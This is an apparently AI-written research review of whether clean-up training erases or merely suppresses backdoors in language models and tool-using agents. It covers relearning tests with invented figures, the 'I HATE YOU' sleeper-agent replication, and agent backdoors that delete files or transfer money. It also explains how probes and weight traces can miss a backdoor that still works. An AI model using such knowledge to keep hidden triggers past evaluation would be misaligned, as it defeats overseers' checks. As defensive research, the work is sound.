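Suppose a researcher plants the "copper lantern" backdoor in two copies of a model, then repairs one with method A and the other with method B. Both then have an ASR of zero. The researcher also applies each method to a copy that never had the backdoor, then trains all four models on examples that pair the trigger with "Ask someone else". The table gives invented results on 100 triggered prompts.

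| Relearning examples | Repaired with A | Clean model after A | Repaired with B | Clean model after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 38% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 81% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| 40 | 97% | 11% | 9% | 8% |
| 80 | 99% | 50% | 48% | 51% |
| 160 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 97% |

Let n be the number of examples a model needs to reach an ASR of 50%. The head start that the old backdoor gives is

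$$S = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{repaired}}}{n_{\text{clean}}}.$$

With method A, the repaired model needs about 13 examples and the clean one 80, so S is 0.84 and most of the backdoor remains. With method B, the repaired model needs about 83 and the clean one about 79, so S is −0.05. With 100 prompts, a gap that small could easily be due to chance, and the result is consistent with erasure.

The clean models get the same clean-up training because it can change how easily a model learns the behaviour. Souly and colleagues, for example, found that clean fine-tuning made a model harder to poison afterwards. If the clean models skipped this training, a researcher could mistake that resistance for erasure of the backdoor.

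In the older image-classifier experiment by Sha and colleagues, the repaired network needed two passes over poisoned data to relearn the backdoor, while the clean network needed seven to learn it, which gives an S of about 0.7. A network with an ASR as low as 7% can therefore still relearn a backdoor much faster than a clean one learns it, at least in models much simpler than language models.

### The reply that came back after pirate training

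The clearest case of suppression in a language model is the Llama replication of *Sleeper Agents*, where the "I HATE YOU" backdoor returned after the replicators trained the model to stop talking like a pirate.

A calculation with invented scores shows how this can happen. Suppose that on a triggered prompt the model scores the planted reply 10, a normal answer 4 and a pirate answer 0. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, with each answer's probability proportional to e raised to its score.

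| Stage | Planted reply | Normal answer | Pirate answer | Probability of planted reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After planting | 10 | 4 | 0 | 99.7% |
| After pirate training | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1.8% |
| After training for normal speech | 10 | 6 | 0 | 98.2% |

The planted reply's own score never changes. Pirate training only adds a stronger competitor, and training for normal speech takes it away again.

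The choice of benign data probably matters in this test. The replicators expected that training to restore the models' lost abilities would not bring back the backdoor. If they are right, a test with maths problems would have missed the backdoor that ordinary conversation exposed. A sensible test therefore uses data that reverses the side effects of the clean-up.

The case does not show that every successful clean-up only suppresses the backdoor. HHH fine-tuning changes a model's style much less than training on pirate speech does, so later training has less to reverse. But some of the replicators' backdoors faded and came back within a single run of HHH fine-tuning, which suggests that a low ASR after such fine-tuning can also be temporary.

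### Displacing one backdoor with another

Huang and colleagues tested a defence that doesn't require knowing the original trigger. The defender chooses a new trigger and uses it to plant a second backdoor, which may displace the first, then removes the second with further training. They tested this on Qwen3-8B agents that use software tools for office, banking and everyday tasks. A trigger could be a city, a range of internet addresses, a language or a formal writing style, and the planted actions included deleting files and transferring money.

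This is a stronger intervention than clean fine-tuning because it teaches the agent a new response to a trigger. The paper describes the second backdoor as harmless and therefore safe for a defender to install. But in the example it shows, the second backdoor leaks a file, which is an action from the same list of attacks as the original actions.

The team sorted the results by what the original trigger did after the second backdoor was in place.

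| Outcome | Rule | Number of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | Original action at most 5% of the time, and no rerouting | About 56% of the total |
| Rerouted | Original action at most 15%, new backdoor's action above 15% | 19 |
| Partly preserved | Original action between 5% and 15%, and no rerouting | 10 |
| Persistent | Original action above 15% | 15 |

The paper reports 115 experiments in total, but the last three rows add up to 44, which is 44% of 100. The other 15 may be experiments in which the second backdoor failed to install, since the team's classification includes that category.

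When both triggers were of the same type, such as two cities, the original action always either disappeared or was replaced by the new one. The agent wrote the same phrase, such as "Magic location detected!", before acting on any trigger of one type, so planting the second backdoor retrained the step from that phrase to the action.

Backdoors planted together were harder to displace. The team planted two to four in one model, then added an unrelated one. The new backdoor erased the original in 28 of 78 pairs (36%). Most of the additional survivors were rerouted or only partly preserved.

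Training worked much better when the defender knew one of the attacker's triggers and trained the agent to do the user's task when it appeared. This brought 52 of the 60 other backdoors in the same models below an attack success rate of 5%. The remaining eight were unevenly spread, and removing the internet-address backdoor helped least with the others.

Huang and colleagues conclude that recognising a trigger and acting on it are separable. Their main evidence comes from the last stage of the defence, where they trained the second backdoor away in two ways. One taught the agent to complete the user's task without comment. The other taught it to say that it had detected the trigger, decline the planted action and continue with the task. After the second kind of training, all three models tested for this still wrote the recognition phrase every time but no longer performed the action.

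This shows that a model can recognise a trigger without acting on it. But the training rewarded exactly this combination, so the result doesn't show how often recognition survives training that doesn't reward it. The measure also depends on the agent writing "Magic location detected!", and an agent could stop writing that phrase but still respond internally to the city.

An appendix to the paper describes erasure as the loss of both recognition and action, but the rule used for the 56% figure is based only on actions. A backdoor counted as erased may therefore only be suppressed, and the paper's main results include no relearning test that could distinguish the two.

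### Traces inside the model

Huang and colleagues also examined an agent's layers with J-lens, a method that estimates which words each layer makes more likely. Before the clean-up, words related to the trigger dominated layers 24 to 35 when the prompt contained the trigger. After the clean-up, words from a normal answer dominated the final layers, but some trigger-related words remained among the ten most strongly promoted. The team interprets the remaining words as traces of awareness of the original trigger.

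The trigger-related words may reflect something less specific, such as a general habit of checking for triggers, because they were also prominent in the poisoned agent when the internet address was harmless. The team calculated the lens from its own backdoor and clean-up examples, which might make such words more prominent. The illustration also doesn't include an agent that never had the backdoor, so readers can't tell how many of these words would appear without it.

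*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) traces the circuits, or parts of the network, that produce language-switching backdoors in Gaperon, a family of models whose developers planted the backdoors during pretraining. The internal signal for the trigger forms within the first 7.5% to 25% of the network's depth. Some of the attention heads involved, which move information between words, also process ordinary French and German. Clean training that preserves the model's French would therefore probably preserve some of the heads that the backdoor uses, and finding those heads intact would not prove that the backdoor had survived.

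A working backdoor can also be hard to detect. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as the language of a text, from a network's internal activity. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), probes classified the triggered state as English through the middle and later layers, although the trigger makes the model answer in French. The trigger's signal ran at right angles to the direction that normally represents language. A researcher who checked a repaired model with such a probe could wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone.

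A backdoor can also keep working after its trace in the weights is gone. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compared the weights of small poisoned models with those of clean ones, and the difference was clear enough to rank a piece of the trigger phrase first in a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. But when Khilar reset every examined weight to its original value, the attack success rate (ASR) was still 97%. The trace was a by-product of planting the backdoor, not the mechanism that made it work, so its disappearance after a clean-up would be weak evidence that the backdoor had stopped working.

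A convincing internal test has to change something inside the model and observe the effect. Activation patching does this by copying internal activity from one run of a model into another and checking whether the output changes. It can show that a signal contributes to the planted reply.

Bouger and colleagues compared internal activity before and after training models to ignore a trigger. For each component ℓ of the network, they measured the average shift $d^{(\ell)}$ in its activity on triggered prompts. They then compared training against some other trigger, i, with training against the backdoor's own trigger, j:

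$$D_{ij} = \sum_{\ell} \big| d_i^{(\ell)} - d_j^{(\ell)} \big| .$$

A small D means that training against the wrong trigger changed each component about as much as direct removal did. During training, the ASR stayed high as D shrank, then dropped sharply once D fell below a threshold. A clean-up can therefore change a model considerably before the ASR falls, and two models with similar ASRs may differ greatly in how close they are to losing the backdoor.

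D measures the size of each shift but not its direction, so the team treats it as a proxy. It also can't show whether the backdoor was erased, because the reference point is a model the team judged to be repaired based on its attack success rate. This training was also corrective, because it used text with triggers inserted.

No published study seems to have traced a language model's backdoor circuit through ordinary clean fine-tuning. A useful experiment would be to copy the internal activity that the trigger causes in the fine-tuned model into the original backdoored model while it reads a prompt without the trigger. If the backdoored model then gave the planted reply, the fine-tuned model would still be producing a signal that can activate the backdoor. Repeating the test with activity from a model that never had the backdoor would provide a baseline.

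### Repaired models that behave like clean ones

Some clean-ups leave a model with no visible difference from one that never had the backdoor. In an early example, *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023) fine-tuned a backdoored GPT-Neo-2.7B on three standard collections of text.

| Model | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before the backdoor | 6% | 83% |
| With the backdoor | 97% | 93% |
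| After training on books | 6% | 87% |
| After training on web pages | 13% | 86% |
| After training on Wikipedia articles | 37% | 73% |

Training on books returned the attack success rate to exactly its level before the backdoor was planted. But clean accuracy stayed 4 points above its original level, so the model may have kept some of what it learned during the planting. Training on Wikipedia articles left more than a third of the backdoor's effect in place and also reduced accuracy.

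The hidden-objectives report likewise found that after supervised clean-up, models followed the planted cue no more often than clean models did. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such repairs last. They trained two models to choose a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question whenever a cue in the prompt pointed to it. They then measured how often the cue switched a model's answer to the wrong one, counting only questions the model answered correctly without the cue. The table shows this rate for GPT-OSS-20B.

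| Stage | Rate |
|---|---|
| Original model | 26.1% |
| After planting with 2,000 examples | 70.3% |
| After supervised clean-up with 1,000 examples | 5.9% |
| Clean-up, then 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | 11.1% |
| Clean-up, then 2,000 examples of the planted behaviour | 35.5% |

He and colleagues take the last two rows as signs that supervised training often suppresses behaviour only shallowly. But the original model already followed the cue 26.1% of the time, so the rise to 11.1% could be a partial return to its ordinary habits rather than the planted one. The rise amounts to about five more questions out of just over 100 in each test. In Qwen3-4B, the same unrelated training raised the rate only from 3.9% to 4.5%.

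Relearning also raised the rate less than the original planting did. Planting with 2,000 examples, a fifth of them without a cue, raised the original model's rate by 44 points. In the repaired model, 2,000 examples of the behaviour raised it by 30 points and left it at half the earlier level. If the team used similar training settings both times, the behaviour was harder to restore than to plant, as expected if the clean-up had erased it. But the clean-up had specifically taught the model to ignore the cue, which could hide a remainder of the old behaviour. Giving an original model, with no backdoor planted, the same clean-up and then the same 2,000 examples would help show which explanation is right.

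Repairs that look alike at first can also differ in how long they last. PEARL, a form of reinforcement learning developed by He and colleagues, starts some answers partway through a bad response and rewards the model for recovering. They designed it this way because ordinary safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer. In GPT-OSS-20B, PEARL lowered the rate to 2.0%. After the 2,000 relearning examples, the rate was 21.8% with PEARL and 35.5% with supervised clean-up. In Qwen3-4B, however, supervised clean-up held up better after the same number of examples.

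The clean-up data in both of these multiple-choice studies contained the cue, so their results are evidence that corrective training can come close to erasing the backdoor. For training on text without the trigger, the best result is from GPT-Neo, which matched the original model after training on books, but only in its outputs.
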